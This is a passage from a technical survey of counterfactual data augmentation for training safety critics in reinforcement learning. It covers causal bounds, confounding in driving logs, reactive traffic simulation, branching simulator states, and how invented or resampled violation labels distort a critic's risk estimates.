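Suppose outcome 2 occurred. If the outcomes lie on the line in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, the random point was between 0.25 and 0.5, and any point in that range would have given outcome 3 under the other action. If the order is 1, 2, 4, 3, it would have given outcome 4. The order doesn't affect the probabilities, so it can't be inferred from data. Outcome 3 is also a strange answer, because the other action makes it less likely and leaves outcome 2 as likely as before.

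A Gumbel-max model avoids such answers. It gives each possible next state i its own random number g_i and picks the state with the highest total:

$$S' = \arg\max_i \big\{\log P(i \mid s,a) + g_i\big\}.$$

The numbers come from the Gumbel distribution, which makes each state win with exactly the probability the model assigns to it. To compute a counterfactual, one draws sets of numbers under which the recorded state wins, replaces the log-probabilities with those for the other action, and checks which state wins. The model has a property that Oberst and Sontag call counterfactual stability, which means that one outcome can replace another only if the change of action multiplies the new outcome's probability by a larger factor than the old one's. In the example, outcome 2 can turn into outcome 4 but not into outcome 3.

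In the pallet example, going right instead of left raises the probability of a safe pass from 0.7 to 0.9 and lowers that of a violation from 0.3 to 0.1. The model therefore implies that a pass that was safe on the left would also have been safe on the right, so the counterfactual risk is 0. This is correct for the group but wrong for the single person. Oberst and Sontag state that data cannot test assumptions of this kind.

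### Bounds over many causal models

The alternative is to report a range for the counterfactual risk. *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2026) represents chance at each step as a random draw of a list that gives the next state for every state and action. Each row of the pallet table is such a list, for one state and two actions with two possible outcomes. The range runs from the lowest to the highest counterfactual risk under any probability distribution over these lists that reproduces the known transition probabilities.

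With |S| states and |A| actions, there are |S|^(|S||A|) lists, or 10²⁰ for ten states and two actions. *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) replaced the search with formulas that apply when the transition probabilities are known exactly. The 2026 paper extends them to probabilities estimated from data, which are known only to within an interval.

Without further assumptions, the range is often as wide as 0 to 1, and it grows over several steps. Lally and colleagues therefore also assume counterfactual stability, and that observing an outcome can't make it less likely in the counterfactual. This makes their bounds much narrower, but the bounds cover only causal models that satisfy both assumptions. In the pallet example, stability rules out the single-person warehouse, so the range of 0 to 1/7 shrinks to exactly 0.

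In one test on a small grid, a policy's true average return was 333. The average bounds were 183 and 398 with 10,000 recorded paths, 241 and 389 with a million, and 249 and 387 with the exact probabilities. Most of the remaining gap between the bounds therefore comes from not knowing the causal model, and more recordings would not remove it.

Lally and colleagues also compared policies chosen with their bounds and policies chosen with a Gumbel-max model, scoring each by its worst result across the permitted causal models. On a frozen-lake crossing task, the policy chosen with the bounds scored 34.6 and the Gumbel-max policy scored −4.8. This test favours the method that plans for the worst case, but it shows how much can depend on the choice of causal model, which can't be tested. The bounds are most useful for analysing incidents. In a recorded run that ended in a fire, changing one action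 would have kept most counterfactual paths away from the fire, though none would have reached the goal. Changing two actions would have brought more than 60% of the paths to the goal.

### Drivers who brake for someone the log omits

So far, chance had no influence on which way the robot went. Now suppose we have 1,000 recordings of cars approaching a crossing. Each recording contains the car's position, speed and action, but not whether a pedestrian was present. A pedestrian is present 10% of the time, and every driver who sees one brakes.

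| Situation | Recordings | Logged action | Logged outcome | Outcome if forced to drive on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pedestrian | 900 | Drive on | Safe | Safe |
| Pedestrian | 100 | Brake | Safe | Collision |

Every logged "drive on" was safe, so a dynamics model trained on this log predicts that driving on is always safe. Yet a car that always drove on would hit someone in 10% of cases. In the notation of causal inference, where "do" marks an action that someone forces regardless of the circumstances,

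$$P(\text{collision} \mid \text{drive on}) = 0, \qquad P(\text{collision} \mid \mathrm{do}(\text{drive on})) = 0.1.$$

A larger log or a better network would only bring the prediction closer to 0. Perturbation methods are especially prone to this error. If one takes any of the 100 braking recordings and replaces "brake" with "drive on", the model predicts a safe outcome even though the car would certainly have hit someone.

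The pedestrian is a confounder, a variable that affects both the action and its outcome. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a version of the Markov decision process that allows for hidden confounders. *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that the standard version leaves them out because it describes a learner that chooses its own actions, and such a learner can't act on information it doesn't have.

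A variable missing from the log is harmless if the driver couldn't see it either. If the pedestrians had stepped out from behind a van, drivers would have driven on and hit some of them, and the log would show the correct risk. *WhatIf* states that logged and forced actions have the same outcomes if the recorded history contains everything that influenced the choice of action and every action of interest had some chance of occurring in that situation. A robot's log often fails the first condition when a person is steering or has a hand on the stop button.

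Recombining recordings does not fix this. In *On Counterfactual Data Augmentation Under Confounding*, Reddy, Bachu and colleagues (2023) studied the problem using images of handwritten digits in which, for example, the digit 1 was usually white on green. Cutting the images into patches and mixing them makes new pictures, but within each patch the digit still has its usual colours. An augmentation breaks the link only if it sets the shape independently of the colours. CoDA, the swapping method of Pitis and colleagues, is similar to mixing patches. It can put another vehicle beside the car, but it copies "drive on" together with the empty crossing that made it safe.

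### Assuming the worst about what drivers saw

Even though the log leaves out the pedestrians, it puts bounds on the risk of driving on. Drivers drove on 90% of the time, always safely. The log doesn't show what would have happened if they had also driven on in the 10% of cases where they braked, so the risk of forcing "drive on" lies between 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 0 = 0 and 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.1. The true risk here is 0.1. If the drivers had braked out of habit, it would be 0, but the log would give the same bounds.

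These limits are least informative for rare actions. If drivers took an action only 1% of the time, and always safely, its risk could be anything from 0 to 0.99. Perturbation methods mostly need to evaluate such actions.

Huang, Bo and Zhang (2026) turn this worst-case reasoning into a training method, CauCRL, in *Counterfactual Rollouts for Offline Contrastive Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*. They train a model to predict what would have happened under action a, given that the demonstrator chose a′. If the two actions are the same, the prediction must match the recordings. If they differ, training pulls the prediction toward bad states, such as lava, from a second dataset of inexpert behaviour. A smoothness limit keeps the prediction from changing abruptly between similar actions. To simulate a step, CauCRL draws a likely demonstrator action a′, combines it with the learner's own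 action, and samples the next state. In the crossing example, one step in ten would combine "drive on" with a driver who braked, and the model would predict a bad outcome.

CauCRL was tested on three navigation tasks in which the demonstrator could see a hazard that the learner couldn't. In the first, a short route of about 13 steps runs beside lava, and an unfavourable wind pushes the agent into it. The demonstrator waits until the wind is favourable. CauCRL always took a safe route of about 39 steps and reached the goal in 91.9% of attempts. Standard contrastive learning, which trains on the recorded futures, took the short route and reached the goal in 51.3%.

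The second task has a shortcut across three swamp cells, each of which traps the agent with probability 0.3. CauCRL took the detour around the swamp and always succeeded. Three of the four competing methods succeeded 34.7% of the time, close to the 0.7³ = 34.3% expected from always taking the shortcut.

The third task most resembles a safety log without violations. A four-legged robot can take a direct route through two rockfall zones, and the demonstrator crosses only when no rocks are falling, so the recordings contain no collisions with rocks. CauCRL succeeded in 81.5% of attempts and standard contrastive learning in 62.9%. But for this task, Huang and colleagues also trained the model on forced crossings, in which they overrode the demonstrator's decision to wait and recorded the robot being hit. This extra data supplies the collisions missing from the original recordings, so the result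 doesn't show that pessimism alone can replace such data.

### Traffic that does not react

An invented outcome can be wrong even if the log records everyone involved, because other people may react differently when the action changes. Suppose an algorithm alters a recorded drive so that the car slows down, and replays the surrounding traffic unchanged. The driver behind would have braked, but the replayed vehicle hits the car, and the algorithm stores a violation that would not have occurred.

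*AETHER* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested four self-driving systems in simulated scenes reconstructed from real recordings. It ran 656 episodes twice, once with replayed traffic and once with vehicles that follow their recorded paths but brake when something is in the way. Collisions that were not the tested car's fault occurred in 195 episodes with replayed traffic and 9 with reactive traffic. Of the replay collisions, 98% were rear-end collisions, and only 6% followed hard braking by the tested car. The number of episodes with a collision that was the tested car's fault rose from 113 to 139 with reactive traffic, a difference that could be due to chance.

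For a safety critic, this error is worse than random noise. If most false violations come from vehicles that hit a slowing car from behind, the critic will tend to learn that slowing down is dangerous.

Simulating the reactions fixes most of these cases, but the same altered drive can then be labelled safe or unsafe depending on the assumptions about how people drive. In *Apollo World* (2026), reactive vehicles removed 87% of the collisions caused by replay in ordinary scenes and 94% in safety-critical ones. In a set of dense-traffic scenes, the tested car collided in 2.1% of cases with the other drivers at the simulator's most cautious setting, 3.8% at the default and 15.6% at the most aggressive.

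Training the other vehicles to imitate real drivers doesn't fully solve this either. *ReactSim-Bench* (2026) found that when the tested car leaves its recorded path, learned traffic models cause far fewer collisions than replay, but still many more than when the car stays on that path. The models learned from drivers responding to the recorded car, so an altered car puts the models in unfamiliar situations. Models that matched recorded driving more closely did not always react better.

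Training driving policies with reactive traffic improves them only modestly. In *SimScale* (2025), it raised one driving score from 43.7 to 44.4 and another from 45.6 to 46.7. In *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction* (2026), it reduced collisions in the first second by more than 23%, but replayed traffic gave better results between four and six seconds. An equal mix of the two was the most robust. These results are for policies, which may well tolerate false collisions better than a critic that has to learn where the danger is.

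Replaying other agents' recorded behavior is valid until one of them would have responded to the change. If a driver needs about a second to notice the altered car and react, the first second of the other vehicles' recorded movement is usable, and one can cut the recording after that.

### CounterScene changes one driver

One can change another agent's behaviour instead of the robot's. *CounterScene* (Jing, Hao and colleagues, 2026) starts from a recorded scene that ended safely, for example because a driver on a side road waited. It then changes that driver's behaviour and uses a learned traffic model to simulate how everyone else reacts.

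CounterScene first chooses which vehicle to change. If two vehicles will cross paths, it computes a danger score from their relative speed and the difference between their arrival times at the crossing point:

$$\text{score} = \frac{v_{\text{rel}}}{\Delta t + 0.5}.$$

Vehicles in the same lane get a score based on closing speed and distance. At a closing speed of 10 m/s, a gap of 2 seconds scores 4 and a gap of half a second scores 10.

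The traffic model is a diffusion model, which turns random noise into trajectories over many small steps. At each step, CounterScene nudges only the chosen vehicle toward the crossing point. In the second half of the process, it also shrinks the target difference in arrival times from half the original gap to zero. The nudges are weak while the trajectories are taking shape and become stronger later. A penalty on jerky movement keeps the vehicle's path plausible.

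Jing and colleagues tested this on 100 recorded scenes, generating 16 versions of each and keeping the most dangerous one. Over horizons of 8 to 10 seconds, the chosen vehicle collided with the recording car in 22.7% of scenes, compared with 15.3% for STRIVE, the competing method with the most collisions. The trajectories also stayed closer to the original recording than those of any competitor. When they stopped shrinking the arrival gap, the collision rate over shorter horizons fell from 11.0% to 7.5%.

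The choice of vehicle affected realism more than it affected the collision rate. Choosing at random instead of by danger score lowered the collision rate only slightly, from 11.0% to 10.0%. But it raised the average distance from the recorded trajectories by about 40%, because the model had to steer an unsuitable vehicle into a collision.

CounterScene generates test scenes and does not train a safety critic. Using the scenes to estimate risk would be a mistake, because the method keeps the most dangerous of 16 versions and so selects them by outcome. If a manoeuvre ended in a collision 5% of the time, there would be a 56% chance of at least one collision in 16 independent attempts. The scenes are also not strict counterfactuals, because the method never infers the chance events of the original recording. The other drivers may therefore behave differently for reasons unrelated to the change.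 The "causal" selection uses a score computed from speeds and distances, which gives a sensible guess about who prevented the collision but doesn't test it.

### Running two actions from one simulator state

A simulator lets an experimenter compare two actions directly by saving the complete state, running the first action, restoring the state and running the second. A hidden pedestrian doesn't distort the comparison, because the saved state includes every simulated pedestrian and the experimenter picks the action regardless of who is there. Other vehicles react in both runs if they are part of the simulation.

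In the *WhatIf* design, which has no reported results yet, the two branches of each pair use the same random seed, so they share chance events. The pairs would train and test a model that infers hidden properties such as mass and friction from a recording, then predicts the result of another action under the same conditions. One planned experiment gives the demonstrator information that the log omits, to check that the predictions fail when, in theory, they should.

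A shared seed works only if both branches use their random numbers in the same order. If the first action causes a contact and the simulator draws an extra number for it, every later chance event differs between the branches. A shared seed also doesn't solve the pallet problem. The programmer chooses how a simulator turns random numbers into outcomes, so two simulators with identical probabilities can give different results for what would have happened on one occasion. This doesn't matter for training a critic, since fresh seeds give the right average.

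Lee, Jeong and colleagues (2026) report results in *SafeBranch*, which trains a vision-language model, one that handles both images and text, to direct a simulated household robot. In one task, the robot has to put a peach on a dirty plate, and a safety rule requires it to wipe the plate first. When the robot breaks a rule, another model, GPT-4o, finds the step responsible and writes a short piece of advice. SafeBranch restores the simulator to that step and lets the robot choose again with the advice. It then deletes the advice and stores the unsafe and safe choices as a pair made in identical situations. Training makes the safe choice more likely relative to the unsafe one.

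After training, the robot completed 9 of 32 test tasks (28.1%) without breaking a rule, up from 1 (3.1%). Imitating only the safe choices gave 7, so training on pairs had only a small advantage over imitation on this set. Lee and colleagues also used these 32 tasks to decide which version of the network to keep. On 138 altered tasks with unfamiliar target objects, safe completions rose from 4.8% to 46.9%, compared with 43.4% for imitation. The robot completed fewer tasks overall, safely or not, falling from 80.3% to 69.4% on the altered set.

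Pairing whole safe and unsafe runs did much worse, with no safe completions on the 32 tasks. Such runs differ in many steps, so the training signal doesn't show which step mattered. A safety critic could benefit from branch pairs for the same reason, though Lee and colleagues train only the robot's policy. To train a critic, one would have to run each action several times from the restored state, because SafeBranch starts from runs that went wrong. A critic that treated the outcomes in its pairs as certain would assign a risk of 1 to an action that fails three times in ten. A preference between two actions doesn't depend on the risk estimate.

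SafeBranch needs a simulator that can restore its state exactly and report when a rule is broken. For physical robots, Lee and colleagues suggest that an operator could stop an unsafe action before it happens and supply a safe one for the same observation. Nobody would then see what the unsafe action would have led to. If the operator reacts to something the robot's sensors miss, the pair of unsafe and safe actions also has the same kind of hidden cause as the drivers' log.

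## What do invented labels do to the safety critic trained on them?

A safety critic learns the value of each state partly from the values of the states that follow it, so one wrong label can distort its estimates for states whose own labels are correct. How far the error spreads depends on whether the label is falsely safe or falsely unsafe, and on the critic's update rule.

### One wrong transition in a chain of four states

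Suppose a robot slides toward a wall through states A, B, C and D, where D is contact with the wall. It can brake or steer, but it is going too fast for either to help, so both actions lead from A to B, B to C and C to D. A, B and C are therefore infeasible. Under the worst-value rule, with h at −1 for safe states and +1 for D, a state k steps from the wall has the value −1 + 2γ^k. With γ = 0.99, C gets 0.98, B gets 0.96 and A gets 0.94. All three values are positive, so the critic correctly labels the states infeasible.

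Now an augmentation method adds one false transition, in which the robot steers in C and stops in a safe spot with the value −1. The rule takes the minimum over actions, so the value of C drops to −1 at the next update, followed by B one update later and then A. This single transition makes the whole chain look recoverable, and it would do the same to any longer chain leading to C.

Real examples of the same action limit the damage from a false escape. If the log contains nine transitions in which steering in C ended at the wall, averaging them with the invented one gives about 0.78, and C stays infeasible. A false escape does the most harm when the log has no examples of the action, and augmentation is meant to supply such examples.

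The opposite error is milder. Suppose the robot is slower, so that either action in C stops it in time. A false transition in which steering hits the wall raises the value of steering to 0.98, but braking still has the value −1, so the minimum doesn't change. The error matters if the data contain no braking in C, or if the network generalises from steering to braking.

A critic that follows the probability rule averages over the actions its policy takes. The table is for a policy that brakes half the time and steers the other half, with γ = 1 for the averaging critic.

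| Data for state C | Worst-value estimate for A | Averaged risk for A |
|---|---|---|
| Both actions hit the wall (true) | 0.94, infeasible | 1 |
| Both hit the wall, but steering falsely escapes | −1, feasible | 0.5 |
| Both actions stop in time (true) | −1, feasible | 0 |
| Both stop in time, but steering falsely hits the wall | −1, feasible | 0.5 |

Both errors shift the averaged risk by the same amount. But a false escape has a limited effect on this critic only while the policy stays the same. In Thananjeyan and colleagues' method, a recovery policy learns to lower the estimated risk, so it would learn to steer in C. Once it always steers there, the estimated risk of the whole chain is 0.

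The softened minimum that Xue and colleagues use in PROCO lies between the two rules. With the weights used in their navigation tasks, ten violating transitions are enough to outweigh one false escape. PROCO also keeps only rollouts that contain a violation, which makes false escapes unlikely.

Wrong values spread in the same way when the goal is reward. *Mitigating Value Hallucination in Dyna-Style Planning via Multistep Predecessor Models* (Aminmansour, Jafferjee and Imani, 2020) proposes that agents go wrong when they update real states toward the values of simulated ones, and its experiments support this. Its remedy is to run the dynamics model backward from a real state, predict which earlier states could have led there, and update those simulated states toward the real state's value. For a safety critic, the useful starting points would be real violations, but a log of careful driving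 contains these only if someone relabels it with a new constraint.

### When violations become too common

Even if every invented violation is correct, adding thousands of them changes how common violations are in the training data. A critic that estimates the probability of a violation then learns how often violations occur in the augmented dataset instead of in the world.

If we know both frequencies, we can correct for the difference. Let π be the share of real cases that are violations and π_t their share of the training set. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. By Bayes' rule, the odds of a violation in a situation x are

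$$\frac{P(\text{violation} \mid x)}{P(\text{safe} \mid x)} = \frac{P(x \mid \text{violation})}{P(x \mid \text{safe})} \cdot \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}.$$

If the added violations look like the real ones, they leave the first factor on the right alone and change only the second, from π/(1−π) to π_t/(1−π_t). Swapping that factor back gives

$$\text{real odds} = \text{training odds} \times \frac{\pi}{1-\pi} \times \frac{1-\pi_t}{\pi_t}.$$

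Suppose violations are 0.1% of real cases and half of the training set. If the critic outputs 0.9, the odds of a violation are 9 in the training set but 9 × 1/999, or about 0.009, in real cases, which is a risk of about 0.9%. A robot that hands control to its recovery policy whenever the output exceeds 0.1 therefore switches when the real risk exceeds about 1 in 9,000. To switch at a real risk of 10%, it would need a threshold of about 0.991.

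*Learning When Training Data are Costly* (2011) describes an equivalent adjustment for decision trees, which output a probability directly. A critic that looks several steps ahead needs the correction during training. Suppose each of three steps carries a 1% risk of skidding into a wall, and augmentation raises violations to half of the examples at each step. The critic learns a total risk of 1 − 0.5³ = 0.875. Applying the formula to that figure gives 6.6%, but the true risk is 1 − 0.99³, or about 3.0%. The formula fails because the critic has already compounded the inflated risks. Weighting the training examples corrects the risk at each step before the critic combines them. Each violating transition counts 0.01/0.5 = 0.02 times, and each safe one counts 0.99/0.5 = 1.98 times.

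None of this matters much if each state and action has only one possible outcome. In that case, extra violations elsewhere in the dataset affect which states the network fits most closely, but they don't change the correct value of any state.

### When the odds correction fails

The formula assumes that invented violations occur in the same situations as real ones. Methods that target the safety boundary deliberately break this assumption. In the made-up example below, most real violations happen at very high speed, but all the invented ones are near misses at moderate speed that went slightly wrong. Violations are again 0.1% of real cases and half of the training set.

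| Situation | Share of real violations | Share of invented violations | Share of safe cases | True risk | Risk after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to the wall at moderate speed | 10% | 100% | 5% | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| Very high speed | 90% | 0% | 0.1% | 47% | 0% |

The corrected risk is ten times too high near the wall. The critic's training data contains no violations at high speed, so its risk estimate there is zero, and multiplying it by any factor leaves it at zero.

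*The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (2026) shows this failure with SMOTE, a standard technique that creates new examples of a rare class by interpolating between existing ones. The correction left the ranking of cases unchanged, and the calibration error (the typical gap between predicted and observed frequencies) rose from 0.090 to 0.096. Only isotonic regression, which fits a rising curve from the classifier's scores to the frequencies observed in held-out data, repaired the calibration. A safety engineer would need real violations to fit that curve.

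Statisticians have become sceptical of balancing datasets. The review *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026) cites a study of logistic regression in which balancing led to strongly overestimated risks and detected the rare class no better than lowering the decision threshold did. In another study, of 1,566 medical prediction models, over- and undersampling generally failed to improve the ranking of patients and also inflated the predicted risks. Avoiding balancing is good advice when the data contain some violations, but if a log contains none, a classifier has no examples of violations to learn from, and changing the threshold will not help.

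### How much invented data to use

Few experiments vary the amount of invented data and also measure safety. Pitis and colleagues, for example, compared mixing ratios for CoDA by measuring success at Pong.

PROCO provides better evidence. Each time it generates data, it draws 50,000 recorded states, simulates one step from each, and repeats this for a set number of passes. Xue and colleagues varied the number of passes on their 17 tasks:

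| Passes | Normalised cost | Safe tasks | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.77 | 12 | 0.16 |
| 5 | 0.70 | 11 | 0.16 |
| 10 | 0.60 | 15 | 0.14 |

More invented violations made the policy somewhat safer and slightly less useful, but costs on individual tasks varied considerably between training runs. On the timed task, all ten passes took about two minutes, compared with nearly two hours for training the policy, so computing time is no reason to stop at two.

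Another option is to fix the share of unsafe examples in each training batch. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* does this for a simulated four-legged robot, using real failures from the simulator. The safe buffer supplies only 20% of each batch. The paper describes the critic's output as the probability of staying up over the next few steps, but a critic trained on this mixture can't give the true probability. If 1% of the states the robot visits were followed by a fall, an estimated risk of 50% would correspond to a real risk of about 0.25%. The robot's safety filter can work without true frequencies because it mainly depends on which changes to an action make it safer, but a person reading the output as a probability would be misled.

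The share can also change during training. In *Real-DRL* (2025), a method for learning on physical machines, the number of rare near-limit examples in a batch grows as the machine approaches its safety limit, until they fill the batch, so the learner trains on dangerous cases when they matter most. A single odds correction would not work for a critic that should output probabilities, because π_t changes from batch to batch.

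### Lower weights for doubtful labels

In the four-legged robot's data, a state is labelled unsafe if the robot falls within a set number of steps. That label is very likely right for a state just before the fall, but the robot might still have recovered from an earlier one. The training loss therefore multiplies the weight of an unsafe label by 0.95 for every step between the state and the fall. The weight is 0.77 five steps before the fall and 0.28 at 25 steps before.

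The same paper compares this critic with SafeFall, a fall predictor from 2025 that divides each run into a safe first part, an ambiguous middle and an unsafe last tenth of a second. On flat ground with random pushes, the critic with graded weights predicted falls an average of 30 steps (0.6 seconds) ahead, compared with 12 steps for SafeFall. The critic also raised false alarms in more of the safe episodes, 7.4% compared with SafeFall's 1.6%. The two predictors differ in other ways, including the number of networks, so the weights probably explain only part of these differences.

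Invented labels could also get graded weights. The weight could fall with each simulated step, since the dynamics model's errors accumulate, or when the networks in an ensemble disagree about the next state. But lowering the weight of violations also lowers their effective frequency, so π_t in the odds correction must be the weighted share of violations.

### Why the reward critic should not see the invented data

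A reward critic, like a worst-value safety critic, usually assumes that the agent will take the best available action. If an invented transition falsely leads to a large reward, that value therefore spreads to earlier states, as with the false escape from C. Using violating rollouts to train only the safety critic avoids this and limits the harm from a bad rollout to excessive caution.

Xue and colleagues tested a variant of PROCO that used all rollouts to train every critic and the policy, and it lost most of its reward. The variant both included the harmless rollouts and trained the reward critic and policy on invented data, so the result doesn't show which change caused the loss.

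Real violations can also make a policy less safe. When Xue and colleagues returned more of the benchmark's unsafe recordings to the training set, PROCO's cost rose moderately. They suspect the policy, which learns partly by imitation, had begun to copy the unsafe actions. So it is probably best to keep violating data, whether real or invented, away from any part of the system that learns by imitation.

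### Being pessimistic instead

One can also invent no violations and make the critic assume the worst where data are thin. The conservative safety critic of Bharadhwaj and colleagues does this with its extra loss term, which favours recorded actions over the policy's own. For a critic stored as a simple table, setting the derivative of the loss to zero gives

$$Q(s,a) = \text{ordinary target} + \alpha\left(\frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\beta(a \mid s)} - 1\right),$$

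where π is now the policy, β(a|s) is the share of recorded actions in state s that were a, and α sets the strength of the pessimism. Suppose α is 0.1 and the policy coasts 80% of the time in a state where the log shows coasting only 20% of the time. The estimated risk of coasting rises by 0.3. Braking, with the shares reversed, drops by 0.075.

In a log without violations, the critic's risk estimates come only from this term. They then depend on how the policy's actions differ from those in the log, and contain no information about walls. If the policy acts exactly as the log does, the term is zero and so is every risk estimate.

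Bharadhwaj and colleagues designed the critic for an agent that explores and sometimes fails. With such an agent, it cut the rate of catastrophic failures during training by up to half compared with earlier methods in simulated navigation, pushing and walking tasks. Even with the permitted failure rate set to zero, the agent still failed quite a few times early in training, because the critic was not yet accurate.

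Offline methods that estimate costs conservatively perform much worse without violations to learn from. PROCO's experiments include two such methods, CCAC and CPQ. On data with the violations removed, CCAC had an average normalised cost of 12.55 and met the safety threshold in 3 of 17 tasks. Its reward in all three was zero or negative, so it was evidently not accomplishing the task. CPQ's average cost was 17.58, which fell to 4.33 when Xue and colleagues added PROCO's rollouts. One speed-limit task accounts for part of the drop, but without it the cost still falls from 13.2 to 4.6. CPQ's reward also fell, from 0.39 to 0.09.

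### Pessimism only where the critic is unsure

Raising the risk estimate everywhere can blur the boundary the policy needs to steer around. In *Safe But Not Sorry*, Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues (2026) therefore scale this pessimism by the critic's uncertainty, which they measure by how strongly a sample would shift the network's parameters. They double the penalty if the predicted cost is above the batch average.

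Their method also invents labels. After each update, it takes the state-action pairs the critic is least certain about and gives each a cost interpolated from nearby pairs the critic is confident about. This is reasonable where risk changes gradually, but if a narrow hazard lies between two safe neighbours, the interpolated label wrongly marks it as safe.

The table shows average cost and reward per episode. The plain critic has no pessimism.

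| Task | Cost, plain | Cost, conservative | Cost, uncertainty-based | Reward, plain | Reward, conservative | Reward, uncertainty-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CarGoal1 | 1.02 | 1.03 | 0.96 | 6.60 | 6.56 | 6.55 |
| CarGoal2 | 5.65 | 5.28 | 5.05 | 7.54 | 8.65 | 8.84 |
| CarButton1 | 5.96 | 5.57 | 6.01 | 5.12 | 5.48 | 6.38 |
| CarButton2 | 4.04 | 6.49 | 6.32 | 2.48 | 6.45 | 7.69 |
| FetchReach | 3.18 | 3.91 | 3.20 | 1.98 | −1.53 | 3.92 |
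| HalfCheetah | 0.32 | 2.71 | 0.20 | 3.19 | 4.13 | 3.76 |

The uncertainty-based critic had a lower cost than the conservative one in five of the six tasks, though many of the differences were small compared with the variation in the results. Removing the interpolated labels raised the cost in all six.

Comparing the learned hazard maps with the true one in CarGoal2 reveals more about the boundary. Bethell and colleagues measured how closely the slope of each map, which gives the policy the direction toward safety, matched the true slope. The error was 1.95 for the conservative critic, 0.58 for the plain critic and 0.10 for the uncertainty-based one. The conservative critic was best at giving safe and unsafe places different values, but it also blurred the hazards most. All three critics had violations to learn from, so the test doesn't show how they would behave if trained on a log without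 any.

Other recent methods use several predictions to make pessimistic cost estimates. *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains four cost critics and builds each training target from the higher of two randomly drawn estimates, which makes a single low estimate less likely to make an action look safe. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (2026) has each critic predict a range of possible costs and discards the lowest ones. Both methods guard against chance underestimates, but neither can detect a wrong label. If four critics all train on the false escape from C, all four will predict that C is safe, and if every recorded cost is zero, discarding the lowest predicted costs leaves only zeros.

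### Two different boundaries

Suppose a log shows a robot driving at 1 and 2 m/s but never closer than 1.5 metres to a wall. The robot can stop within 0.25 metres at 1 m/s and within 1 metre at 2 m/s. A critic that is pessimistic about unfamiliar states would put the safety boundary near 1.5 metres at both speeds, because the data end there. Training on invented rollouts, with the right rule and an accurate model, can teach the critic that the boundary depends on speed.

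Pessimism also fails by underestimating risk when the log includes a state from which only an operator's stop saved the robot. The critic treats that state as familiar and safe, but a rollout that continues from it without the operator would hit the wall.

Errors in the model carry over into the invented data. If the model overestimates braking strength by a quarter, the rollouts put the boundary for 2 m/s at 0.8 metres. A critic trained on them may also have low estimated uncertainty there, because the invented examples make the region look well covered. Anyone combining the two approaches should therefore measure uncertainty on the real recordings alone.
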